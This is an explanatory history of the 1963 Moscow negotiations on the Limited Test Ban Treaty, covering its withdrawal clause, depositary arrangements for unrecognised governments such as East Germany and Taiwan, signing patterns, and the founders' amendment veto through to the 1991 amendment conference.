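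The Soviet side made its own changes to Article I. Gromyko noticed that the American wording, which mentioned territorial and high seas, might not cover explosions in lakes and other inland waters. Harriman and Hailsham accepted the Soviet "under water" instead. Gromyko also wanted a sentence saying that the rule on leaking underground explosions would not hinder a later ban on all tests. Hailsham called the first version "unintelligible", and Harriman suspected it was meant as propaganda. They agreed on new wording during a recess on 22 July, which is why the final Article I refers to a future treaty banning all tests.

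### A way out of the treaty

The withdrawal clause came up at every session with Gromyko from 16 to 22 July. He did not deny that a government might one day have reasons to leave, but he asked why the treaty should "relish this possibility". Hailsham sympathised, and remarked that it was hard to talk about divorce on entering a marriage. But as a lawyer, he thought that if governments already had certain dangers in mind, they should write them down and require notice, because otherwise a party might leave suddenly.

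The Soviets were concerned about France, and the Americans about China. Gromyko had repeated on 16 July that Moscow would "examine" the situation if France went on testing. Harriman replied that his government would feel differently about a withdrawal clause if Moscow could assure it that China would join within a reasonable time or would not become a danger. Gromyko could not give that assurance, and he denied that the two cases were alike, because France was already a nuclear power. Hailsham pointed out that once China had tested, the Americans would see no difference between them.

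The negotiators briefly considered leaving the clause out and having each government state its reservations publicly. Hailsham said he would rather accept a treaty with this defect than have none. Harriman refused because the Senate might then add its own reservations, including some Moscow would find distasteful. When Gromyko asked on 17 July whether the Senate might object to a treaty without the clause, Harriman said that was an understatement and that approval might be impossible.

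Citing the Senate was convenient because Gromyko could not test the claim, but American officials were saying the same thing in private. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18* records Ball's doubt that senators would approve even a treaty with a withdrawal clause if the clause was as loose as the one Moscow was offering.

Six versions of the clause show how the two sides converged:

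| Date | Proposed by | When a party could leave |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | United States | Another party breaks the treaty, or any other state does what the treaty forbids |
| 18 July | Soviet Union | "Extraordinary circumstances", as the departing state judges them |
| 19 July | United States | A nuclear explosion has occurred "in prohibited environments" |
| 20 July | United States | The same, with "three environments previously described" in place of "prohibited environments" |
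| 20 July | Soviet Union | As on 18 July, but "related to the contents of the treaty" |
| 22 July | All three | "Extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty", have jeopardised its supreme interests |

*Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, which Harriman wrote with Adrian Fisher, his chief treaty draftsman, contains the American draft of the withdrawal clause from 17 July. Harriman offered to call it a "duration clause" to make it sound less like an exit. The draft began by saying that the treaty was expected to last indefinitely and that all states were expected to join, particularly those able to carry out a forbidden explosion. Gromyko remarked that the substance was the same as before.

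On 18 July he nevertheless produced a Soviet clause. He said that it avoided any mention of violators and that withdrawal was simply an exercise of sovereignty. The State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18* describes Harriman's first reaction as interested. The first reaction in Washington was hostile. Ball told Kennedy that senators would call a treaty "illusory" if a party could leave for reasons unrelated to testing. He added that the Soviet Union had given a similar justification for resuming testing in 1961.

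Washington had demanded a right to leave but now wanted to narrow it, while Moscow was offering a very broad one after opposing any such right. Moscow probably did so because Gromyko thought sovereign states could leave anyway, so the clause mattered mainly for how the treaty looked. The Americans needed a clause that would let them withdraw in response to China but still convince senators that the treaty bound the Soviet Union.

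In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Rusk gave Harriman a legal argument for a withdrawal clause. A state always has the *power* to abandon a treaty if its supreme interests are in danger, but it has the *right* to do so only if another party breaks the treaty, international law recognises an exception, or the treaty itself provides for withdrawal. In Rusk's view, a clause therefore did not reduce sovereignty, and it did less harm to the dignity of treaties than a departure with no legal basis. He suggested that an informal talk along these lines might ease the tension.

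The session on 19 July had grown tense. Harriman said that Washington insisted on a reference to nuclear explosions and hinted that the talks might break down over it. Gromyko replied that nobody should tell him to accept a position or have no agreement. According to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, Hailsham then asked whether Moscow would object to any mention of a nuclear event, even if the wording implied no violation. Gromyko answered, "Yes, indeed!" He explained that broader language would cover explosions and that all of them would understand what it meant.

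Gromyko shifted his position the next morning. Harriman had brought one change, replacing the phrase "prohibited environments", which Gromyko called very minor. Gromyko also offered a new Soviet version, in which the circumstances had to be "related to the contents of the treaty". Hailsham thought this a substantial improvement, and Harriman promised to consult Washington, according to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*. When senior officials in Washington met the next day, a Sunday, they found the negotiations reasonably satisfactory, and McCone said a clause of this kind would do.

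The last step changed the English translation but not the Russian text. On 22 July Harriman proposed replacing "contents" with "subject matter" and "circumstances" with "events". The State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22* reports that Gromyko agreed.

Gromyko kept any mention of violators or explosions out of the withdrawal clause, and Harriman limited it to events related to nuclear testing. Each party decides for itself whether such an event is serious enough to justify leaving. A French test could therefore give Moscow a reason to withdraw, and a Chinese test could give Washington one, although the treaty names neither France nor China.

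The compromise may also have suited the Americans better than their own first draft. Under that draft, a government had to wait at least 60 days after the offending explosion before giving notice, and at least another 60 before leaving, so the earliest possible exit was 120 days after the explosion. The final clause requires three months' notice, with no waiting period beforehand, and does not require an explosion. This mattered because the meeting with Kennedy on 23 July concluded that the United States would not withdraw merely because China refused to sign, but would reconsider if China seemed about to test. The early American drafts would have given the United States no right to leave at that point, because they required a forbidden act to have taken place already.

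Neither government dropped its reservation. On 22 July Gromyko told the others that Moscow might issue a formal statement about France before the treaty took effect. Washington instructed Harriman to reply that the United States would then have to issue a similar statement about China. It also told him to ask the Russians to say nothing if de Gaulle announced at his next press conference that France would not sign.

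Harriman tried once more to have the text refer to the absent powers. At a private meeting on 22 July, he suggested a sentence that said the three governments expected, or hoped, that all countries would join. Harriman reported in *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23* that Gromyko doubted it would be useful. The final treaty is open to all states but expresses no hope that they will join.

### The pact that needed NATO's consent

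The Soviet Union wanted the test ban to come with a non-aggression pact, in which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact would promise not to attack each other. Khrushchev had raised the two together in his East Berlin speech on 2 July. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* (1963), calls the link ambiguous, and he did little to clarify it in Moscow. He handed over a draft pact with his draft test ban on 15 July, but Harriman came away believing that Khrushchev would sign the test ban without the pact.

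Khrushchev admitted that the pact would produce few specific results, but he argued that a test ban alone would not stop the arms race and that people also wanted some promise of peace. One obstacle was East Germany, a Warsaw Pact member that NATO governments did not recognise. Khrushchev said he was not trying to gain recognition for it indirectly, and that lawyers could find wording that avoided this.

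When Harriman discussed the draft pact on 17 July, he thought much of it acceptable but asked for two additions. One was a system of fixed control posts to guard against surprise attack, which Khrushchev had proposed two days earlier. The other was a promise not to interfere with access to West Berlin, which lay inside East Germany. The Americans and British had agreed beforehand that any such pact must protect this access. Gromyko called the response disappointing and later said that tying Berlin to the pact would mean "burying" it.

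The Western delegates also had no authority to conclude a pact. Harriman told Gromyko on 18 July that he could not get permission from thirteen other NATO governments to negotiate for them. He could offer only to report the discussion and mention it in the communiqué, the public statement at the end of the talks. Gromyko pressed for both agreements to be signed at the same time. On 19 July he called the pact the main difficulty and presented a full text of the test ban, on the assumption that the delegations would agree on the pact too.

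Harriman had begun to worry that Moscow would hold up the treaty, but his superiors were calmer. At the meeting on 18 July, someone complained that the delegation had "pact fever". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, and the others present agreed that the Soviets wanted a test ban and would come round if the Americans waited.

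At a private meeting on 23 July, Gromyko asked whether the American and British governments would keep discussing the non-aggression pact and seek an understanding on it. Harriman and Hailsham said yes. In return, Gromyko said that Moscow would no longer make the test ban depend on the pact, Harriman reported in *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23*. Hailsham also told Gromyko that the draft pact would be a positive step, but insisted that he could not commit Macmillan.

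The wording of the communiqué was still unsettled. Harriman felt he should accommodate the Russians on it, since they had given up the link, but Kennedy wanted him to insist on language that could not suggest a commitment. In the two sentences they agreed on, recorded in the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations to the Moscow Nuclear* (1963), the delegations reported that they had discussed the Soviet proposal and that the three governments would inform their allies and consult them about continuing the discussions, "with the purpose of achieving agreement satisfactory to all participants".

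Three governments could finish the test ban by themselves because it bound only the states that chose to join it. The non-aggression pact was a short pledge not to attack, but it was harder to agree because it would have bound governments that were absent from the talks. Some of them, above all West Germany and France, were likely to object.

### Why the treaty is in English and Russian

A treaty usually specifies which language versions are authoritative, in case they differ. English and Russian were the obvious choices because the three drafters spoke them, but there was difficulty over French.

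Harriman and Fisher thought the French might be offended if the treaty left out their language, and equally offended if it included French while France was not a party. They wanted to prepare originals in English and Russian and leave out the article on languages. But on 19 July the Soviet members of the drafting committee refused to drop the article, and the Americans agreed to keep it, Harriman and Fisher reported in *Telegram 224 from Moscow, July 19*. The treaty therefore has an article on its languages, which does not include French.

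Because the treaty had only two official languages, the negotiators could make Harriman's changes to the English text of the withdrawal clause on 22 July without checking them against a third version. But every later member whose language was neither English nor Russian would accept obligations in a foreign language. The telegrams do not show anyone in Moscow discussing that.

The treaty's title and preamble caused less trouble, but they show how much both sides were thinking about people outside the negotiations. Gromyko wanted the title to refer only to nuclear weapon tests, because readers unfamiliar with the subject would find it clearer. Harriman wanted it to name the three environments, so that nobody would think the ban covered all tests. The final title does both. In the preamble, the Soviet side insisted on "general and complete disarmament", and Harriman wanted to link this to stronger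 institutions for keeping the peace. They settled for a reference to the objectives of the United Nations.

### Britain's part, and what the allies heard

Three delegations negotiated the treaty, but the British one had limited freedom. At a lunch in London on 12 July, Macmillan agreed to tell Hailsham to support the American position on any point of disagreement. Macmillan also agreed that Harriman should raise China with Khrushchev alone. *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (Harriman, 1963) records both arrangements. A note to the telegram adds that Hailsham understood his instructions in much the same way, as requiring him to accept whatever three-environment ban Washington and Moscow agreed on.

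Harriman took advantage of this. On 17 July he gave Gromyko a new withdrawal clause that the British government had not had a chance to approve. Hailsham had seen it shortly before the meeting and suggested a change, which Harriman rejected, according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. Three days later Hailsham said he could accept either the Soviet or the American version of two other articles. Harriman, whose text had taken months of work in Washington, cared more about which version they used.

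Wilson said his own minister, Hailsham, had received little more than a couple of hours' briefing and was "elephantine" in the talks, while the Americans had spent the previous month preparing. The British had expected Harriman to bring a small team and were stunned by the team he brought. Wilson admired Harriman but thought Gromyko was the most professional negotiator of the three.

This may be unfair to Hailsham. He was the first to object to France's place in the Soviet draft, his question on 19 July got Gromyko to state exactly what he would not accept, and he wrote the first version of the communiqué's passage on the pact. Wilson was talking to a former colleague from a year at Harvard, and might not have put it so strongly in an official report.

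The other allies had less influence than Britain. Hailsham told Gromyko on 22 July that some of them were suspicious of Harriman's mission and that he and Harriman had to show they were keeping their word. The French in particular disliked how closely the Americans and British worked together, which he attributed partly to their common language. Both envoys said repeatedly that they could not settle matters without consulting their allies. This argument was useful to them because they were usually explaining why they could not agree to the pact, but Washington was worried too. When American newspapers reported that the delegation was proposing declarations on non-aggression, Rusk asked the delegation to correct the story before it caused trouble.

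On 24 July Kennedy still wanted to make sure that the French, Italians and Germans knew about the negotiations. The next night Macmillan told the House of Commons that Britain had kept in close touch with its NATO allies throughout the final talks, and that he and Kennedy had sent de Gaulle personal messages that day (Hansard, 1963). By then the test ban text was finished, so the allies could only decide whether to sign it, though they could still prevent a non-aggression pact.

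Two days earlier, the Labour MP John Stonehouse had warned that success in Moscow would be a Pyrrhic victory if countries that wanted nuclear weapons ignored the agreement, and had asked Prime Minister Macmillan what he planned to do about France and China. Macmillan replied, "The first thing is to get the agreement" (Hansard 1963, 23 July).

The last remaining argument was over ratifications from governments that some of the founders did not recognise. Summaries in the State Department's *July 1963* show that Gromyko objected on 25 July to the way the treaty would handle them. Harriman reached an oral understanding with him, telephoned the White House, and initialled the treaty with Gromyko and Hailsham that day.

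## How could governments that did not recognise each other join the same treaty?

Article III opens the treaty "to all States", but in 1963 governments disagreed about which places were states and who governed them. Recognising a government means accepting it as the lawful government of a state. The United States did not recognise East Germany or the People's Republic of China, the Communist government in Beijing. The Soviet Union did not recognise the rival Republic of China under Chiang Kai-shek, which had retreated to Taiwan in 1949 and still held China's seat at the United Nations. A government that accepted an unrecognised regime as a treaty partner might seem to recognise it without meaning to.

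On the last afternoon in Moscow, the three founders agreed that each would accept documents from the governments it chose, refuse them from the rest, and say nothing about what the other two accepted. They did not write this understanding into the treaty, and they never settled who counted as a state.

### Earlier attempts to say who could join

The first Soviet draft, in 1958, had no provision for other states to join, according to Jacobson and Stein. In July 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that "any other state or authority" could be invited to join. *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law* (Schwelb 1964) reports that the American delegate explained that "authority" would cover regimes that few governments recognised, so nobody would have to decide their status first. The Soviet delegation called the proposal "incorrect" and "reactionary", and suggested opening the treaty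 to "all other States" that accepted its obligations. The Western side dropped "authority" in April 1961 but still held that no state should be able to join automatically.

Many other treaties of the period admitted only members of the United Nations or its agencies, parties to the statute of the International Court of Justice, and states that the General Assembly invited. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 admitted any UN member but gave each of its founders a veto over any other state. Either rule would have let the West keep East Germany out, so Moscow would probably have rejected both. The 1963 treaty's wording is close to the Soviet proposal of 1960.

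### From one depositary to three

When a treaty has only one depositary government, that government has to decide whether each document it receives is valid, and its decision affects every other party. On 16 July Gromyko proposed the Soviet Union for the role, since the talks were in Moscow. Harriman suggested finding a neutral country instead, and Hailsham said he did not attach much importance to the question. The text they initialled nine days later named all three governments as depositaries.

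Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, believed the treaty had three depositaries, rather than the one in the Western draft, because the negotiators hoped to avoid the problem of recognising East Germany. The State Department's Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* records that he told Robert McNamara this on 5 August. The Soviet side had a similar interest. According to an archive's summary of a Czechoslovak foreign ministry paper, Gregor's *Explanatory Memorandum [on the Limited Test Ban Treaty]* (1963), Moscow wanted to be a depositary so that it could block governments it did not recognise, namely Taiwan and West Germany. The mention of West Germany is probably an error, since Moscow had established diplomatic relations with Bonn in 1955.

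Article III requires states to deposit their documents "with the Governments of the Original Parties", but does not specify whether they must deposit them with all three depositaries or only one. If all three were required, any founder could keep a government out by refusing its document. If one was enough, the Soviet Union could end up in a treaty with Chiang Kai-shek's government.

### The last afternoon in Moscow

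Gromyko objected to Chiang by name on 24 July, which alarmed Washington. The next morning Harriman sent Gromyko a letter proposing that an unrecognised government need not deposit its ratification with all three depositaries but would still be bound by the treaty. When the delegations met that afternoon, Gromyko handed over a reply rejecting any accession by Chiang. Harriman read it and asked for a private meeting, which he described in *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25*.

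Harriman asked Gromyko to take the letter back. Chiang had strong support in the US Senate, and Harriman said that having such a letter would make his government's position in the Senate impossible. He said he would also have to answer with a similar letter about Beijing. Gromyko said that his letter was only a reply, so he would withdraw it if Harriman withdrew his own. Both men took their letters back.

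Gromyko then distinguished two kinds of non-recognition. The Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations with Franco's Spain or Portugal but accepted that their governments existed, whereas it did not accept that Chiang's government existed.

Hailsham was also concerned that a government whose ratification the depositaries accepted would become a party, with a vote on amendments. He suggested that an unrecognised government could instead declare itself bound, without becoming a party or gaining a vote. Gromyko thought this differed little from the American position. Harriman then proposed that a government could deposit its ratification with whichever founder recognised it, and become a party if the other two accepted copies. Hailsham pointed out that this would give each founder a veto over governments it did not recognise.

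Harriman's position shifted during the talks. He first said that a letter about Chiang would force him to write that the United States would never accept Beijing's accession. Later he said that Washington would not object if Beijing joined. The second statement was closer to American policy, since he kept repeating that his government wanted as many members as possible.

Gromyko offered a solution on the condition that nobody wrote it down. If Chiang sent his ratification to Moscow, the Soviet Union would refuse it. If Washington accepted it, Moscow would consider the act unlawful but would not say so at the time. The same would apply in reverse to East Germany, whose ratification Moscow would accept and Washington could refuse. Harriman asked whether he could describe the Soviet reservation without naming anyone. Gromyko agreed that Harriman could say "x", as long as Harriman understood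 who "x" was.

Hailsham was angry that Harriman had sent his morning letter without telling him, and he expected the dispute to delay the treaty by another day. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide on the delegation, prevented the delay by suggesting that they telephone Washington at once. According to *Harriman's Personal Notes on Meeting with Gromyko, July 25*, the Soviet hosts placed the call at seven o'clock. When Kaysen reached McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy was on another line with Macmillan, and Bundy apparently asked him to interrupt that call.

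Kaysen read out wording that Harriman and Hailsham had agreed on. The transcript, the Office of the Historian's *Telephone Conversation between Bundy and Kaysen, July 25*, is garbled in places, but it is the nearest thing to a text of the understanding:

1. An unrecognised government may deposit its document with any one of the three depositaries.
2. That depositary may notify the other two, and if they accept, the accession is binding.
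3. Neither of them has to accept. If one refuses, the obligation between it and the new member is "not clearly made valid".
4. After a refusal, nobody comments further.
5. Harriman may use this explanation to defend the treaty at home.

Bundy checked that none of this affected recognition, consulted the president, and came back to ask when they would initial the treaty. Harriman returned to the meeting room and asked Gromyko where the copies were.

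### East Germany

East Germany signed only in Moscow, on 8 August, the first day it could. It deposited its ratification there on 30 December.

Article III requires each depositary to inform the other signatories of every signature. The Soviet Union therefore sent Britain a list of the governments that had signed in Moscow, which included East Germany. On 16 August Britain replied that it could not accept the notice about East Germany because it did not recognise East Germany as a sovereign state. The understanding allowed this refusal, but it became public the next day, when Reuters reported it. The New Zealand newspaper The Press carried the report in *Test-Ban Signing* (1963). On 27 August Britain issued a general statement, reprinted in the UK Government's *UK Depositary Status List*, that no signature, deposit or notification by an unrecognised regime would bring about its recognition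 by any other state.

The Soviet Union regarded East Germany as a full party to the treaty. Rusk told the Senate that the United States did not have to accept notice of East Germany's signature, but that the East German regime would still have committed itself to obey the treaty. The State Department's legal adviser cited the American response when East Germany joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the victims of war. The United States had replied that it did not recognise the country but noted its promise to apply the rules.

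Georg Schwarzenberger, an international lawyer in London, objected that the depositaries "cannot have it both ways". As Schwelb quotes him, a government that refuses to treat East Germany as a state cannot also claim that the treaty binds it. A government that wants East Germany to be bound is treating it as a subject of international law. Schwarzenberger made the same complaint about the Soviet attitude to Taiwan. His logic is hard to fault, but the founders had left the question open on purpose, because Washington wanted East Germany to obey the ban without having to say whether East Germany was a state.

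### How West Germany was persuaded

The West German government claimed that it alone was entitled to speak for the German people, and its allies supported the claim. If both German governments signed the same treaty, the claim might look weaker.

By the time McNamara visited him in Bonn, Adenauer was more worried about the withdrawal clause than the depositaries. Article IV says that each party may leave "in exercising its national sovereignty". Because East Germany would be a party, Adenauer thought this wording would expressly recognise its sovereignty and set a precedent for later agreements. He told McNamara that the United States had got far too little in return for this concession, and complained that it had consulted no European ally except Britain beforehand.

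The phrase resembles Gromyko's argument in Moscow that withdrawal was simply an exercise of sovereignty. Wilhelm Cornides, a German commentator whom Schwelb cites, found it hard to believe that the Americans and British had completely missed its meaning for the two Germanies, and was sure that the Russians had not. The surviving American telegrams do not show anyone discussing Germany in connection with the phrase, which suggests that the Western negotiators had other worries about the clause.

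Gerhard Schröder, the West German foreign minister, was more willing to sign than Adenauer. On 1 August he proposed that Rusk make a reassuring statement while in Moscow to sign the treaty. George Ball said this was impossible, but that Rusk could make such a statement to the Senate on 12 August. Kennedy discussed the German objections with McNamara, Ball and Bundy on 5 August (JFK Library, *Germany and Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1963) and wrote to Adenauer the next day. On 8 August Kennedy told the Senate that the treaty would not "alter the status of unrecognized regimes" (Bechhoefer, *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect*, 1973).

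Rusk then went to Bonn himself. Time's *The Nonsigners* credits his visit for West Germany's decision to sign, which left France as the only holdout in the Western camp. West Germany signed on 19 August, two weeks after Adenauer had said he would do nothing definite before the parliament reconvened in October. The American assurances did not change the treaty's wording, but they gave Bonn public statements to cite if anyone later claimed that it or its allies had recognised East Germany.

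When West Germany ratified the treaty on 1 December 1964, it declared that the treaty would also apply to West Berlin, subject to the powers that the wartime Allies still held there.

### Taiwan

The Republic of China signed in Washington on 23 August 1963 and deposited its ratification there on 18 May 1964. UNODA places both acts in Moscow. That must be a mistake, because Gromyko had said that Moscow would refuse such a document, and the U.S. Department of State records the signature in Washington.

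Britain could not help Taiwan either, because it had recognised the government in Beijing in 1950. In a parliamentary answer of 18 November 1963, the British foreign secretary listed the "Governments" that had signed and then, separately, three sets of "authorities": the East Germans, the Chinese Nationalists in "Formosa" (Taiwan) and the Yemenis (Hansard, 1963). Yemen was in a civil war. The United States and the Soviet Union had accepted its republican government's signature in Washington and Moscow, but Britain still recognised the deposed monarchy, which had not signed.

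The table compares the two main cases. Its last row is inferred from the understanding of 25 July, because no court ever ruled on the question.

| | East Germany | Republic of China (Taiwan) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Moscow, 8 August 1963 | Washington, 23 August 1963 |
| Ratified | Moscow, 30 December 1963 | Washington, 18 May 1964 |
| Founder that accepted it | Soviet Union | United States |
| Founders that did not recognise it | United States, Britain | Soviet Union, Britain |
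| Clearly bound towards | The Soviet Union and others that recognised it | The United States and others that recognised it |

On 1 January 1979 the United States recognised Beijing as the sole legal government of China, so even the depositary that had accepted Taiwan's ratification no longer recognised its government. According to a note in the American status list, the authorities on Taiwan say they will continue to abide by the treaty, and the U.S. Department of State regards them as bound by it. Rusk had said roughly the same about East Germany.

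Lists of members tend to omit these distinctions. *The Test Ban Treaty*, an undated list from the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes "China" and both German states as ordinary members. An American list from the mid-1990s includes East Germany, which no longer existed by then.

### How fast governments signed

The American record shows that 31 governments signed in Washington on 8 August. The total there had reached 78 by the end of the month and 102 by 9 October, the day before the treaty entered into force. Khrushchev called the signing "a referendum on all continents".

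Schwelb counts 105 signatories besides the three founders. He lists Cyprus as a non-signer, but it signed in Washington and London on the first day, so the correct figure is 106. The table uses his breakdown with Cyprus added.

| Where they signed | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| All three capitals | 81 | India, Japan, West Germany |
| Washington and London | 6 | Spain, Portugal, South Korea |
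| Washington and Moscow | 2 | Yemen, Somalia |
| London and Moscow | 1 | Mongolia |
| Washington only | 13 | Taiwan, South Vietnam, Guatemala |
| Moscow only | 3 | East Germany, Ukraine, Byelorussia |

Most governments signed in all three capitals, which avoided any appearance of taking sides. Some of the others had a diplomatic reason not to sign in a particular capital. Spain and Portugal had no relations with the Soviet Union, and the United States did not recognise Mongolia. Small countries such as Togo and Upper Volta, which signed only in Washington, more likely did so for convenience.

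Nine of the 111 members of the United Nations had not signed by 10 October: France, Albania, Cuba, Cambodia, Saudi Arabia, Guinea, Congo (Brazzaville), the Central African Republic and South Africa, which acceded that day. Ratification took much longer, and only 28 of the other signatories had completed it by 20 February 1964.

Seven governments also stated that joining the treaty did not mean recognising another party, according to the American status list. They were Dahomey (now Benin), Cameroon, Guatemala, South Korea, the Philippines, Kuwait and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The Egyptian and Kuwaiti statements concerned Israel, which had also joined. Egypt withdrew its statement in April 1980, after making peace with Israel.

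### Was the uncertainty worth it?

The arrangement let in few states that a more conventional rule would have excluded. Only seven signatories were outside the United Nations. Six of them, including West Germany and Switzerland, would probably have qualified through a UN agency or the International Court, but East Germany would not have. Taiwan already held a UN seat, so it would have qualified too.

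More importantly, the arrangement allowed both Moscow and Washington to agree to the treaty. Moscow would hardly have joined one that excluded its ally East Germany, and Harriman doubted that the Senate would approve one that excluded Chiang's government. Beijing could also have joined through Moscow or London without American consent, so the procedure was not the reason it refused.

The drawback was that nobody could say exactly who the parties were. The treaty has no rule on whether a government that only one founder accepts should count towards the majority needed for an amendment. A party that withdraws must notify "all other Parties", so if the United States had withdrawn, it would have had to decide whether to notify East Germany. These problems would have mattered more if East Germany or Taiwan had had nuclear weapons to test.

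The uncertainty was also easier to accept because of what the treaty banned. When a government stops testing in the atmosphere, all its treaty partners benefit. If East Germany kept its promise to Moscow, it also did what Washington wanted, whether or not it owed Washington anything. This arrangement would work much less well for a treaty in which members inspect one another, because inspectors need a particular government's permission to enter its territory.

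The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 are also open to all states and name the same three governments as depositaries. The later Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 name the UN Secretary-General instead. By then Germany was one country and Beijing held China's seat at the United Nations, so most of the old disputes had gone. The change left Taiwan worse off. It had been able to ratify the 1963 treaty in Washington, but the Secretary-General follows UN practice on who counts as a state, and the United Nations does not treat Taiwan as one.

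## What powers did the three founders keep after others joined?

Every party to the 1963 treaty has the same duties, but the three Original Parties kept some extra rights. Any one of them can block an amendment, and only their ratifications were needed to bring the treaty into force. The other members can propose amendments, force the founders to hold a conference about them, and withdraw from the treaty. In January 1991 a large group of these members tried to use the amendment process to ban underground tests as well.

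### Who can do what

| Power | Each founder | Each later member |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the treaty into force | Its ratification was essential | Its ratification did not count |
| Propose an amendment | Yes | Yes |
| Force a conference | Only with one third of all parties | Only with one third of all parties |
| Block an amendment | Alone | Only if about half of all parties withhold their votes |
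| Receive other states' documents | Yes, as a depositary | No |
| Withdraw on three months' notice | Yes | Yes |

Article II sets out how an amendment passes:

1. A party sends its proposal to the three depositaries, who circulate it to everyone.
2. If at least one third of the parties ask for a conference, the depositaries must call one.
3. A majority of all parties, including all three founders, must approve the text. An absent government therefore has the same effect as one that votes no.
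4. The amendment takes effect once a majority of all parties, again including all three founders, has ratified it.

A founder can stop an amendment at the vote or later, by failing to ratify it. For the United States, this gives the Senate a veto too. Once an amendment takes effect, it binds every party, so later members, unlike the founders, can be bound by a rule they voted against.

### How the negotiators settled the amendment rule

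The veto caused no argument in Moscow. The Western draft required all three founders to agree to any amendment, and Gromyko accepted this on 16 July, when he first went through the text. The same article also required a two-thirds vote of the other parties, and Harriman doubted that Gromyko had taken this in. Harriman explained that the rule was meant for future signatories and that the United States did not want to put too much emphasis on it. Gromyko replied that they could discuss whether the treaty should include any voting rule for the other parties. So for a few days, it was possible that later members would have no vote on amendments.

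On 19 July the Americans proposed a lower threshold for amendments in the drafting committee: a simple majority of all parties would be enough once the founders had approved. Harriman and Fisher reported that the Soviet members refused, but did not record a reason. Three days later Gromyko himself asked whether the rule should be two thirds or a simple majority. Harriman preferred a simple majority because it would make it easier for the three founders "to accomplish what they wished". Gromyko had no objection, according to the State Department record.

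Harriman probably had peaceful explosions in mind. An amendment was now the only way to restore the exception for them, and it would be easier to pass if it needed fewer votes. Nobody ever used the rule for this purpose. The United States ended its programme of peaceful explosions in 1977, and the Soviet Union in 1989.

The lower threshold still took power away from later members. The treaty had 119 parties on 1 January 1990, according to *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). A two-thirds rule would then have let 39 of the 116 later members block an amendment that the founders wanted. Under the rule that Harriman and Gromyko chose, blocking it would have taken 60.

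In other respects the founders kept much less than they had once planned. The Western draft of April 1961 would have set up a control commission of eleven states to run the inspections, with permanent seats for the three founders. According to Jacobson and Stein, each founder could also have vetoed the commission's total budget and the scale of contributions, and the commission would have screened states that applied to join. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over each separate section of the budget. When the negotiators dropped inspections, they no longer needed a commission, so they dropped these powers too. The founders can stop other members from changing the 1963 treaty, but they have no organisation for supervising those members.

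### Why the other members called a conference

The preamble promised further negotiations towards ending all tests, and for the next 25 years the founders largely held those negotiations among themselves. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Alva Myrdal, a Swedish disarmament ambassador, called this a "disgraceful conspiracy between the two superpowers" because she thought it hindered a complete ban. The three founders began talks on a comprehensive treaty in 1977, suspended them after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, and never resumed them. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the comprehensive ban, describes both episodes.

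Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, looked for a way to ban all nuclear tests without waiting for the founders to act. It settled on the amendment procedure in Article II, which could be used to extend the 1963 treaty's ban to underground tests. In August 1988 Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia formally proposed such an amendment. Peace Magazine credits the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles with leading the effort among governments.

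The treaty had 119 parties, so one third was 40 governments. The campaign passed that threshold in March 1989, when Tanzania and Papua New Guinea added their requests. The founders then had to hold a conference, though two of them did not want one.

The treaty sets no deadline for the depositaries to convene an amendment conference. On 2 November 1989 they announced that the conference would open in January 1991 and last up to two weeks, according to a British minister's statement to Parliament recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 04 December 1989 vol 163 cc27-8W* (1989). The opening date was 21 months after the campaign had reached its threshold. The treaty also has no rules of procedure for such a conference and does not specify who pays for it. The parties met in New York in May and June 1990 to work on both questions, according to the document list in UNODA's *PTBT Conference (1990)*.

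### The vote of January 1991

According to the United Nations' *Amendment Conference of the States Parties* (1991), the conference met in New York from 7 to 18 January 1991, and Ali Alatas of Indonesia presided. The proposed amendment came with a draft protocol on verification. Campaigners and representatives of indigenous peoples affected by the tests also addressed the delegates. The press paid little attention because the Gulf War was about to begin.

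The Soviet Union supported a comprehensive ban, but the United States and Britain did not. According to the State Department account in *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, the American government told all the participants that it would block any attempt to amend the treaty. Any one founder could block an amendment, so this one could not pass despite Soviet support.

The amendment's sponsors therefore avoided a vote they were bound to lose. On 17 January nine governments proposed a decision that left the amendment open and asked Alatas to keep consulting the parties, with a view to resuming the conference later. UNIDIR gives the result as 74 votes in favour and 2 against, with 19 abstentions, mostly from NATO members. The United States and Britain cast the two votes against, but they could not veto the decision because it concerned only procedure.

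Those 74 votes were well above the 60 that an amendment needed from the treaty's 119 members. Some of those governments might have hesitated to vote for the amendment itself, but the founders' veto was probably the only thing that stopped it. The two-thirds rule in the original Western draft would have required 78 votes from later members alone, so under that rule the amendment might have failed even without a veto.

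In Hansard's *HC Deb 28 November 1991 vol 199 c575W* (1991), a minister explained Britain's vote by saying that the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, was the best place to discuss testing. The Conference works by consensus, so Britain and the United States could block a treaty there too. Another reason was that Britain expected to keep testing. That autumn its delegate told a United Nations committee that it would have to carry out some underground tests to keep its weapons "safe, effective and up to date".

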